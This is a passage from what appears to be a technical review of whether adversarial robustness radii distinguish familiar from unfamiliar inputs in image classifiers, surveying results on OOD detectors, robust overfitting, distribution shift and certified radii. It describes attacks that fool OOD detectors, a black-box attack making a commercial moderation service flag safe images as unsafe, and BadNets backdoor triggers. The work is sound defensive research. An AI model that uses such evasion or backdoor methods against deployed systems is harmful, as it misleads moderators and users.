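With ordinary training, the median radius was about five times as large for correct answers as for wrong ones, although all the images were in-distribution. Adversarial training increased both medians but left the AUROC for detecting mistakes almost unchanged. In another experiment with a larger CIFAR-10 network, it raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, so its effect on detecting mistakes is unclear. The training budget of 0.001 is also about one-thirtieth of 8/255, and a larger budget might have a different effect.

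Yan and Weng then trained networks to widen the gap. Their method, radius-aware training, applies the most harmful nearby change to each training image the network currently classifies correctly, as adversarial training does. It applies the most helpful nearby change to each image the network gets wrong, so that training does less to move that image far from the boundary. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.959, within the margin of error of the result from adversarial training.

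These results mean that a detector that rejects inputs with small radii will reject many familiar images that the model misclassifies. A user may welcome those rejections, but they count as errors in a test of whether the detector identifies unfamiliar classes. A detector could also score well on that test by detecting uncertainty alone.

PRO's score shifts are open to the same doubt because an equal drop in the lead changes confidence more when the lead is small. In a model with two labels, lowering a lead from 5 to 4.5 reduces confidence by 0.4 percentage points, while lowering a lead from 1 to 0.5 reduces confidence by 11 points. A group of images with smaller leads would thus show larger shifts even if the same perturbation moved every lead equally. This alone could explain some of the gap that Chen and colleagues plotted.

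PRO's better detection is stronger evidence that unfamiliar images are less robust. If every lead fell by the same amount, the images would keep their order and PRO would change neither FPR@95 nor AUROC. PRO greatly improved detection of near-OOD images on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that the leads of unfamiliar images fell more than those of familiar images with similar confidence.

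The results of Sehwag and colleagues also suggest that uncertainty is not the whole explanation. On their CIFAR-10 network, attacks tended to succeed more often on the groups of photographs and noise about which the network was less confident. But the MNIST network was on average 92% confident about noise, and the attack succeeded on every noise image. The CIFAR-10 network was also less confident about MNIST digits than about CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the digits were the hardest images to attack. Because averages for whole datasets can hide differences between images, a cleaner test would match familiar and unfamiliar images one by one for confidence and then compare their radii.

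The radius is a less useful signal on larger problems. On CIFAR-10, it detected mistakes better than plain confidence did, but on ImageNet, with radius-aware training, it had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.868 for confidence. PRO also lost its advantage on ImageNet.

### How robust networks label unseen classes

Sehwag and colleagues' attacks show that an unfamiliar image is often close to a boundary in the worst-case direction, but this does not imply that an adversarially trained network behaves erratically throughout the space between familiar and unfamiliar images.

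In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) removed one class from the training set and examined how the network labelled images of that class. For each image, they found the closest training image by ℓ2 distance between pixels and checked whether the network gave the unseen image the same label. The table gives the average rate of agreement. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output near each training image. Both robust methods used an ℓ2 budget of 2.

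| Training data | Ordinary | Adversarial training | TRADES | Chance, equal label use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 49% | 60% | 59% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24% | 36% | 34% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 18% | 26% | 29% | 5% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1% |

Agreement was above chance for every network, and robust training nearly always increased it, although on ImageNet the increase was too small to show after rounding. This is surprising because pixel distance is a crude measure of similarity. Two photographs can be close just because both have a blue background.

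Yang and colleagues ruled out the explanation that unseen-class images lie within the small regions that robust training protects. They used several attacks to find the nearest adversarial example for each training image in a sample. They then measured the share of unseen-class images that were closer to their nearest training image than that training image's adversarial example was. The share was below 2% for 186 of 190 models. Half of these models used learned features instead of pixels, and their results were similar.

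The network often gives a training image's label to natural images far outside that image's robustness radius, even though an adversarial example lies much closer in some other direction. This fits Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' finding that the distance to the boundary varies greatly with direction. It also counts against the idea that an adversarially trained network fills the space beyond its data with closely packed, arbitrary boundaries. Still, about two thirds of the unseen CIFAR-10 images did not get the label of their nearest neighbour.

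Yang and colleagues measured distances for the training images but did not measure the radii of unseen images. Under the inequality for two differently labelled points, if a training image has a radius of 1 and an unseen image with another label is 10 away, the unseen image's radius could be anything up to 9. If the two images share a label, this pair sets no limit on the radius. Most of the unfamiliar photographs that Sehwag and colleagues attacked may be fragile, but an image can be far from the training data without being fragile.

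### When someone alters the unfamiliar image

The fragility of unfamiliar images helps a detector only if nobody has tampered with the images, because an attacker can often easily raise the scores that the detector can easily lower.

Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector of unfamiliar inputs, on a CIFAR-10 network with a cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images. ODIN flagged more than 78% of the unaltered images from every unfamiliar dataset. The researchers then altered the images to make the network confident in a random label. This was enough to mislead ODIN, because it accepts inputs that the network labels with confidence.

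| Unfamiliar images | ODIN misses at 8/255 | ODIN misses at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% |
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 72.6% | 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% |

Nearly all the altered noise images also passed on a different network, so the apparent exception for noise doesn't hold across networks. A second detector, which uses a classifier trained to be unsure about synthetic unfamiliar images, missed at most 47.5% of altered images from any dataset. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this network's gradients were misleading, because even an attack with no limit on how much it could change an image didn't get every image through. A better attack might have gotten more images past the detector.

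The same weakness affected a commercial system. Sehwag and colleagues took 30 images of digits, clothing and noise that Clarifai's content moderation service labelled "safe". Without access to the model's internals, they altered the images until the service assigned them to unsafe categories such as "explicit" or "drugs". They succeeded with all 30 images and all four unsafe categories, using about 3,000 queries on average. An attacker could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms.

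Adversarial training makes familiar photographs harder to attack but leaves many unfamiliar ones open to manipulation. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way with a budget of 8/255 assigned an average confidence of 78% to the altered ImageNet photographs that reached their target, compared with 74% for unaltered ones. For noise images, the corresponding figures were 86% and 52%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that attacks can manipulate unfamiliar images to mislead detectors, but their benchmark tests of PRO use unattacked images. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by 8/255 can move it eight brightness levels, while PRO's search moves it only a third of a level. If the altered image is well inside a region of high confidence, PRO's search would probably not bring its score back down. The high-confidence attacks that broke region-based classification worked in a similar way.

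### Making unfamiliar inputs robust on purpose

One reply is to train the classifier and the detector together. Sehwag and colleagues added an eleventh label, "background", to a CIFAR-10 network and trained it adversarially on both familiar and unfamiliar images:

α · L(familiar image, its own label) + (1 − α) · L(unfamiliar image, "background")

Each L is the worst-case loss within the budget, and α sets the balance between the two goals. An attacker then has to move an unfamiliar image out of the background region before the model can give it any ordinary label.

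Training with 5,000 ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar images cut the success rate of attacks that started from other ImageNet photographs from 44.9% to 7.4%. Some of the protection carried over to new datasets, as attacks from ImageNet photographs succeeded 15.8% of the time after training with VOC12 photographs instead. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1 percentage point with one unfamiliar dataset and 3.1 points with four, and accuracy under attack hardly changed.

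PRO depends on unfamiliar inputs being fragile, whereas joint training aims to give them a large radius within which the label stays "background". If training succeeds, a detector that rejected only fragile inputs would accept them, and only the label would show that they are unfamiliar. Joint training also needs examples of the inputs it is supposed to reject. Sehwag and colleagues found that varied photographs, such as those in ImageNet and VOC12, gave the broadest protection, but in 2019 they still regarded robustness against all unfamiliar inputs as the main unsolved problem.

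## Does robustness fall from training data to test data to shifted data?

A classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label for a truck, but it does for a new or blurred photograph of a cat, so researchers can attack such photographs and measure its robust accuracy on them. If robustness distinguishes in-distribution data from other data, it should barely fall from training images to test images from the same source, and fall clearly from test images to shifted ones. In adversarially trained networks, it falls at both steps, and the fall from training to test images can be larger.

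### From training images to new ones

Tramèr notes that adversarial training can succeed on every training image and still fail on many new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer training can widen this gap between training and test robustness. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% soon after epoch 100, when they first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% while the worst-case loss on the training images kept falling, a pattern they call robust overfitting.

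Over the same period, the network's accuracy on unaltered test images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. But the share of test images that it labelled correctly and that also withstood the attack, as a fraction of those it labelled correctly, fell from 66% at the peak to 56% by the end. The later epochs therefore reduced the robustness radius of many test images.

The same thing happened on every dataset Rice and colleagues tried. The table gives robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks. For ImageNet, they continued training a network that other researchers had released.

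| Dataset | Budget | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, monitored robust accuracy on them, and kept the version that did best. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on test images, compared with 53.3% for the best version during training. Larger networks were more robust both at their best and at the end of training, but they still overfitted. Standard remedies such as masking part of each image or blending pairs of images did not clearly improve on early stopping.

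Robust overfitting makes training images a misleading reference for setting the cut-off of a detector based on the radius. If a network withstands attacks at 8/255 on all its training images, a detector with a cut-off of 8/255 should reject none of them. On the overfitted CIFAR-10 network, however, that detector would reject at least 44% of the test images that the network labels correctly. The defender therefore needs to choose the cut-off using images that the network has not trained on.

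### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), cited by Rice and colleagues, argue that robustness requires more training data than ordinary accuracy does. A simplified example with two Gaussian classes shows how this can happen.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values, and each value is 1 for one label or −1 for the other, plus random noise with standard deviation 5. A linear classifier reverses the sign of training examples with the second label, then uses the average of all its training examples as its weights. With a single training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. On a new input, the errors in the weights mostly cancel out because each is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time.

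An attacker who can change every value by 0.3 can make all the errors count against the right label at once, which lowers a typical score of 10,000 by about 12,200 and changes the label. With 100 training examples, the noise in the weights has a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the same attack lowers the score by about 3,000.

| Training examples | Typical ℓ∞ radius, training input | Typical ℓ∞ radius, new input | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 |
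|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.25 | 99.99% | About 20% |
| 100 | 1.24 | 0.99 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With one training example, the training input is about 26 times as robust as a new input from the same distribution, because the weights contain a copy of its noise. With 100 examples, a training input is only 1.25 times as robust as a new one. More data here makes new inputs more robust and training inputs less robust, and ordinary accuracy barely reflects the difference between them. Deep networks are far more complicated, but the example explains why a network can need few examples to classify well and many to resist an attack.

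The experiments fit this account. In Rice and colleagues' tests, the only method that clearly beat early stopping was adding data. When they combined early stopping with 500,000 extra photographs labeled by an ordinary classifier, the smaller CIFAR-10 network reached 59.8% robust accuracy.

Later work obtained the extra images from generators. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, used up to 10 million images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. In each epoch, 70% of the training images were generated and 30% were real. For one type of network, the share of test images with a correct label and a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 36/255 rose from 64.4% to 69.1%. For another, the share certified at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 rose from 36.5% to 41.8%. The gap between a network's original training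 and test accuracy was a good predictor of how much the generated images helped, as one would expect if a shortage of data causes the gap. Increasing the number of generated images from 5 million to 10 million made little difference.

Generated images help against attacks too. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists a robust accuracy of 53.5% for a CIFAR-10 network from Rice and colleagues, and 67.3% for a smaller network trained partly on images from a diffusion model. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, reached 73.71%.

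More than a quarter of test images still fail at 8/255, so robustness on new images remains a problem. But the gap between training and test images may be smaller than that figure suggests, because a network trained on 300 million images probably fits each one less closely than it could fit each of CIFAR-10's 50,000.

### Corruptions and new sources of images

OODRobustBench measures how much robustness remains when the images change but the classes stay the same. Li and colleagues tested 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each dataset, they used 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severity levels, as well as four alternative image collections. Some of these collections contain new photographs meant to resemble the originals, and others contain drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects.

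Li and colleagues then attacked the shifted images with the budget each network had trained against. AutoAttack would have been too slow for some 60,000 evaluations, so they used an attack about 32 times faster. They checked ten networks with both attacks, and the results agreed to within 0.6 percentage points on ordinary and shifted images, so the choice of attack does not account for the drops in the table. The last column extrapolates the trend across existing networks to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary test images.

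| Training data | Budget | Average fall in robust accuracy | Projected limit on shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18 points | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 points | 71% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 27 points | 43% |

The paper's headline figures of 18, 31 and 24 points are different because they also include new types of attack on ordinary images.

For most shifts, a linear trend based on robust accuracy on ordinary images explained over 90% of the variation between networks in robust accuracy on shifted images. Croce and colleagues had found a similar correlation in 2021 with far fewer networks. Under the linear trend, Bartoldson and colleagues' network would have a robust accuracy of about 47% on shifted CIFAR-10 images, assuming that training with far more synthetic data has not changed the relationship.

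The pattern broke down for fog, low contrast, noise and artistic images, where networks' results on ordinary images poorly predicted their results on the shifted ones. With fog on ImageNet, a 10-point gain on ordinary images came with a gain of only about 1 point on foggy ones. One CIFAR-10 network lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. A strong average trend therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular network will keep its robustness under a particular shift.

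Li and colleagues observe that robust accuracy fell the most for the most robust networks. In their CIFAR-10 results, the leading ℓ∞ network fell 26 points, from 70.7% to 44.4%, while the weakest network they list fell 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the leading network kept 63% of its original robust accuracy and the weakest kept 58%, so the leading network's larger loss came mostly from its higher starting accuracy.

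### More mistakes or smaller radii?

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and its radius exceeds the budget. A shift can therefore lower robust accuracy just by causing mistakes, even if images have not moved closer to the decision boundary.

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 ordinary photographs correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a radius above the budget, so its robust accuracy is 60%. It labels 60 of 100 blurred photographs correctly, and 40 of those 60 have a radius above the budget, so its robust accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy is 20 points lower on the blurred photographs, but two thirds of the correctly labelled photographs in each group withstand the attack.

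The wrong predictions might also be robust. If 7 of the 10 misclassified ordinary photographs and 27 of the 40 misclassified blurred ones had a radius above the budget, a detector with its cut-off at the budget would pass 67 photographs in each group. It would not separate the two groups, despite the 20-point difference in robust accuracy.

Dividing robust accuracy by ordinary accuracy gives the share of images that withstand the attack among those the network classifies correctly without one. The table shows this share for the networks in OODRobustBench with the highest robust accuracy for each kind of training, and for the weakest listed CIFAR-10 network. The results for shifted data combine all the corruptions and alternative datasets.

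| Network | Ordinary images: correct, robust | Share of correct that are robust | Shifted images: correct, robust | Share of correct that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, strongest | 93.2%, 70.7% | 76% | 76.0%, 44.4% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, weakest listed | 83.3%, 43.3% | 52% | 64.9%, 25.3% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, strongest | 95.5%, 85.0% | 89% | 80.0%, 60.8% | 76% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, strongest | 78.9%, 59.8% | 76% | 45.8%, 23.6% | 51% |

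All four networks make more mistakes on shifted images, and the images they still label correctly have smaller radii. If the strongest ℓ∞ network for CIFAR-10 had remained robust on 76% of the images it labelled correctly, its robust accuracy on shifted images would have been about 58%. Mistakes thus explain about 13 points of its 26-point fall, and smaller radii explain the other 13. On ImageNet, mistakes explain about 25 points of a 36-point fall. The unadjusted figures therefore overstate the loss of robustness.

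These shares compare somewhat different photographs. Blur or fog probably causes the hardest photographs to be misclassified and leaves easier ones among the correctly classified, so a given photograph may lose more of its radius than the table suggests. Including the misclassified photographs might also widen the gap. Yan and Weng found that misclassified images usually had much smaller radii than correctly classified ones, although they measured this on ordinary images.

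A detector with exact radii and a cut-off of 8/255 would reject about 24% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images that the strongest ℓ∞ network labels correctly, and about 42% of the correctly labelled shifted ones. It would detect shifted images poorly, because more than half of the correctly labelled ones would pass. It would also have a drawback as a defence against attacks, because bad weather or a cheap camera would make it reject correctly labelled images more often.

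A network can also classify shifted images well with almost no robustness. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's ranking for corruptions. It labelled 96.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% of shifted ones correctly, better than any adversarially trained network in the table. Its robust accuracy was 1.0% on ordinary images and 0.5% on shifted ones. The radius of a network like this is tiny on both groups and can't be inferred from its accuracy on shifted images.

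### Certified radii under corruption

Certified radii provide a separate check on these results. In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested smoothed classifiers, which return the most common label among noisy copies of an image. They compared training with Gaussian noise alone, with noise and adversarial training, and with noise and an extra objective that enlarges the certified radius.

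Sun and colleagues divided the 15 corruptions for CIFAR-10 into three groups by spatial frequency: high (including random noise and pixelation), middle (blur and elastic distortion) and low (including fog, frost and lower contrast). For all three kinds of classifier, the average certified radius fell much less on high-frequency corruptions than on low-frequency ones. It fell by up to 56% on corruptions in the middle and low groups.

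This average counts every mislabelled image as having a radius of zero, so it falls when the classifier makes more mistakes as well as when radii shrink. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 ordinary images correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.5. The average is 0.45. If fog reduces the number of correct labels to 40, each still with a radius of 0.5, the average falls by 56% to 0.20, even though the images that are still labelled correctly have lost no certified robustness. The 56% drop reported by Sun and colleagues therefore can't be read as a loss of radius alone.

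Sun and colleagues checked that this result didn't depend on their choice of corruptions by adding simple wave patterns to the test images, one frequency at a time. Although the patterns all had an ℓ2 size of 4, their effects on robustness differed greatly. Low- and middle-frequency patterns reduced the average certified radius to below 0.3 for all three training methods, while it stayed high for high-frequency patterns.

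The likely reason is the Gaussian noise in training. It has the same average strength at every frequency, but photographs contain much stronger signals at low frequencies than at high ones. Suppose the broad light and dark areas of an image have a strength of 10, its fine texture 0.5, and the noise 1 at both frequencies. The noise barely affects the broad areas but hides the texture. A network that must classify noisy images learns to rely on the broad areas and ignore the texture. Random noise at test time then does little harm, but fog alters the features the network depends on.

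Adversarially trained networks show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ networks in OODRobustBench lost an average of 8 to 12 points of robust accuracy under the three kinds of noise, compared with 30 under fog and 32 under low contrast. This fits the finding of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the inputs mostly in high frequencies.

Low contrast may also reduce the radius by moving images closer together. Suppose two photographs with the same average brightness and different labels are 10 apart. Halving the contrast of both puts them 5 apart. If the classifier still gives them different labels, their radii can now add up to at most 5 instead of 10. An attack of a given size is therefore in effect stronger. Fog also lowers contrast, so some of its effect may come from this.

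Training on more varied images can recover some of the loss. Sun and colleagues' method, FourierMix, alters training images across a wide range of frequencies and trains the network to classify the altered versions consistently. It improved certified robustness over other methods by an average of 18.3% on shifted versions of CIFAR-10 and 26.3% on shifted versions of CIFAR-100. The weakness at low frequencies therefore seems to depend partly on the training images. If so, a detector's results on foggy images may not carry over to a network trained differently.

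### Robustness in unseen domains

More encouragingly, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) found in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* that robustness carried over to a domain the networks had never seen. They trained the networks on images from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on another, such as sketches. The finding held for both robustness measured by attacks and certified robustness. The certified results covered rotation, translation and scaling as well as changes to individual pixels.

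The table gives their results for adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Each cell shows accuracy on unaltered images, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, then the share of correctly classified images that were robust.

| Dataset | Training domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs and artwork) | 92.8%, 76.0%, 82% | 75.3%, 56.7%, 75% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.0%, 52.3%, 73% | 52.2%, 34.0%, 65% |
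| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 79.7%, 58.8%, 74% | 69.2%, 47.1%, 68% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.6%, 52.9%, 74% | 27.5%, 4.0%, 14% |

These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues because the two groups made different comparisons. Alhamoud and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, and found that adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the unseen PACS domain from 0.3% to 56.7%. Sun and colleagues compared the same networks on ordinary and corrupted images, and found that they were less robust on the corrupted ones. A network that loses 56% of its average certified radius may still have a far larger radius than a network without robust training had even on ordinary images.

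The robustness assumption is about different inputs to the same network, so the relevant comparison is between the two columns of the table. Robust accuracy and the share of correctly labelled images that were robust were both lower in the unseen domain for all four datasets. On three of the datasets, that share fell by only 6 to 8 points. In-distribution inputs may well be more robust on average on those three datasets, but a detector based on the radius would separate the domains poorly.

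Alhamoud and colleagues also tried TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. It gave higher robust accuracy than their main method on the training domains of all four datasets and on all four unseen domains, which agrees with the trend in OODRobustBench. They also found that on medical images with a real-world shift, adversarial training made the network considerably more robust on the new data with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

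TerraIncognita is the clear exception. Its images are all photographs of animals from fixed cameras, and each domain is a different location. Robust accuracy nevertheless fell from 52.9% to 4.0%, and only about one in seven of the correctly labelled images were still labelled correctly under attack. PACS networks kept most of their robustness on a new style of picture, even though that looks like a much bigger change to a person.

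Alhamoud and colleagues tested whether visual similarity could predict these differences. Their metric, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features in a standard network. It did not correlate well with how much robustness carried over. A small radius is therefore an unreliable measure of how far an image has shifted from the training data, at least by this metric. The radius may depend more on whether the shift alters the features that the network uses. In TerraIncognita, for example, a network might rely on the background at each camera's location, but the results do not establish that this was the cause.

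## Which unfamiliar inputs can be more robust than the training data?

Some unfamiliar inputs can have a larger robustness radius than anything in the training set, although blur, fog and new settings usually make photographs less robust. For example, suppose a classifier has two training points with different labels, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and its decision boundary is the line x₁ = 0, which is as far from both points as any boundary can be. Each training point has a radius of 1, but the point (50, 0) has a radius of 50.

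If unfamiliar points are spread evenly over a square that runs from −100 to 100 in both directions, 99% of them have a radius above 1. A detector that rejects small radii then has an AUROC of 0.01, far below chance. An upper cut-off helps only partly. Rejecting radii above 2 would catch (50, 0) but miss (1, 1000), which has a radius of exactly 1, the same as the training points.

### Far from the data in a ReLU network

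Something similar happens in deep networks, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is linear in the input.

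The proof follows a straight line outwards from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually reaches one it never leaves. From there, each score changes at a constant rate. The lead of the label with the fastest-rising score keeps growing, so the network's confidence in that label approaches 100%. This is true in almost every direction, as long as no two labels have identical weights in any region.

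The theorem is about confidence, but the radius grows as well. Because there are finitely many regions, there is a steepest rate L at which the lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead at distance t from the origin is at least ct − k, for some positive constant c and some constant k, then

ρ ≥ (ct − k) / L

For example, let c = 0.5, k = 0 and L = 20. At a distance of 1,000 the lead is at least 500, so the radius is at least 25, and at a distance of 100,000 it is at least 2,500. The exceptions are directions in which the two highest scores rise at the same rate, such as straight up the boundary in the two-point example.

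The proof doesn't depend on how a network was trained, so it also applies to adversarially trained ReLU networks. If their inputs can be any list of numbers, some inputs are more robust than every training image, and the empty-region version of the robustness assumption is false.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, all the bumps are close to zero, so the network's confidence is split almost evenly between the labels. The radius can still be large. An RBF network with one equal bump at each of the two training points gives any input the label of the nearer point, so its boundary is again x₁ = 0. At (50, 0), its confidence is almost exactly 50%, but the radius is 50. A detector based on confidence would therefore reject this input, even though a detector based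 on the radius would accept it.

### The limit on pixel values

An image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, because every pixel value must be between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images.

The limit also caps the radius. A uniformly mid-grey image is at most 0.5 from every other valid image in ℓ∞, so its radius can't exceed 0.5 if the classifier gives any valid image a different label. That cap is about 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In ℓ2, the cap for a 32 by 32 colour image is about 28, while a common training budget is 0.5. Both caps are high enough to allow valid images to be more robust than the training data.

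Hein and colleagues tested how much of the effect remains when pixel values must stay in the valid range. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. They also clipped these scaled images back to valid pixel values and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained by ACET, a method that searches around each noise image for the image that gets the highest confidence and trains the network to give it low confidence.

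| Training data | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Over 95% confident after clipping, ordinary | Over 95% confident after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

As the theorem predicts, a large enough factor always produced high confidence, even with ACET. Clipped images are valid, and many are nearly blank. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1, leaving a white image with darker specks. Ordinary networks almost always had high confidence on such images. Clipping affected the ACET networks much more, so training can change a network's confidence on valid images even though it can't change its confidence infinitely far away.

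These figures are for confidence, and an input with high confidence can still have a small radius. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) gives more direct evidence of how far a single label can extend. It measures the distance from test images to the boundary in many directions, and reports a distance only if the boundary point is a valid image. It reports distances for at least 40% of the directions for an ordinary network and at least 60% for an adversarially trained one. The remaining directions, up to 60% and 40% respectively, had no boundary point to report within the valid range. One label may therefore cover a large part of the pixel range along many lines. But the radius depends on the shortest distance in any direction, so an image on all of those lines could still be fragile.

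### Noise and plain images

In an ordinary network, an unfamiliar input can be more robust than the training data without having a large radius. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that ordinary training moves the decision boundary closer to both training and test images, and keeps doing so after error rates are low. With adversarial training, the average distance to the boundary stayed relatively high.

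Results for noise are mixed. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures how far an image must move before a network classifies it as a truck. Across a range of networks, uniform noise consistently had to move slightly farther than natural images of other classes. But the radius depends on the nearest other label, which may not be "truck". On Sehwag and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, Gaussian noise was much easier to attack than familiar photographs. The two experiments used different networks, norms and kinds of noise, so neither gives a general rule.

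In that same test, MNIST digits were harder to attack than the familiar photographs, which makes them the clearest measured exception on a network trained against bounded perturbations. Part of the reason may be the limit on pixel values. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make a grey pixel up to eight levels lighter or darker, but can only make a black pixel lighter. If the best attack would darken half the pixels, it loses about half its effect on a black background. The same would apply to blank black or white images, which Sehwag and colleagues didn't test.

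Plain images are provably the most robust inputs for one kind of classifier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses a digit classifier that first turns each pixel black if its value is below 0.5 and white if it is above. Most small changes disappear at this step, so the classifier is highly robust in ℓ∞.

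No change smaller than 0.5 can affect the classifier's answer on an image made only of pure black and pure white pixels. This is true of blank images and of random patterns of black and white dots. Real digits usually have some grey pixels along their edges, so smaller changes can affect the answer. No image can have a radius much above 0.5, because changes of that size can switch every pixel. Random dots therefore reach the maximum radius, which real digits can at best equal. The empty-region version fails for this classifier even among valid images.

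This might also help explain why Sehwag and colleagues' attack on an adversarially trained MNIST network succeeded on every Gaussian noise image. Gaussian noise contains many intermediate pixel values. If the network had learned something like a brightness cut-off, small changes would push many of those values across it. Noise made only of black and white pixels might then have been much harder to attack.

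### Unfamiliar images with familiar features

An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar image so that its internal features are nearly the same as a familiar one's. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) did this in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* with a chest X-ray, a lung CT scan and an image of random noise. They altered each image within a fixed limit until its features in the network's last internal layer nearly matched those of an ImageNet photograph, and repeated this for 1,000 photographs. The average mismatch was usually below 0.1% of the largest feature value.

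Such matches are possible because the network discards most of the information in an image. One of the tested networks reduced 150,528 pixel values to 512 features. Liang and colleagues show that even with a single linear layer, an image can move any distance in some directions without changing the output.

Any detector that uses only the last layer's features will give the altered scan almost the same score as the photograph it imitates. When the starting image was noise, a confidence-based detector had an AUROC of 0.500 on both networks. Liu and Qin's fDBD has the same weakness because it measures distances to the decision boundaries in the last layer.

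The pixel radius might still differ, because two images can have the same features even if one image's features change much faster as its pixels change. A limited alteration created the match, so a similar one may destroy it. These images therefore show that unfamiliar inputs can be as robust as familiar ones in feature space, but not whether the same is true in pixel space.

Training can make a network's confidence scores robust on unfamiliar images. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained networks to have provably low confidence on unfamiliar images and all slightly altered versions of them. For a photograph of a chimpanzee given to a CIFAR-10 network, they proved that no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.01 could raise the confidence above 22.7%. Without such training, networks that gave the unaltered photograph low confidence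 could become overconfident after a change of this size. The guarantee applies to the confidence score and not the predicted label, but it means that scores can be highly robust on unfamiliar images that a detector correctly rejects.

### Backdoored inputs

Training can also make harmful inputs robust. Zhao and colleagues tested this with BadNets, a standard backdoor attack. Their MNIST network was 99.05% accurate on ordinary test digits. They computed CLEVER scores for 100 correctly classified digits, with and without the backdoor trigger. These scores estimate an input's distance to a different label.

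| Distance to | Ordinary digits | Backdoored digits |
|---|---|---|
| Any other label | 0.0098 | 0.0200 |
| The second-ranked label | 0.0173 | 0.0432 |
| The least likely label | 0.0187 | 0.0489 |

Backdoored digits scored at least twice as high in all three comparisons. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁴⁰ for the first row), but the comparisons used only one network and one way of adding a trigger.

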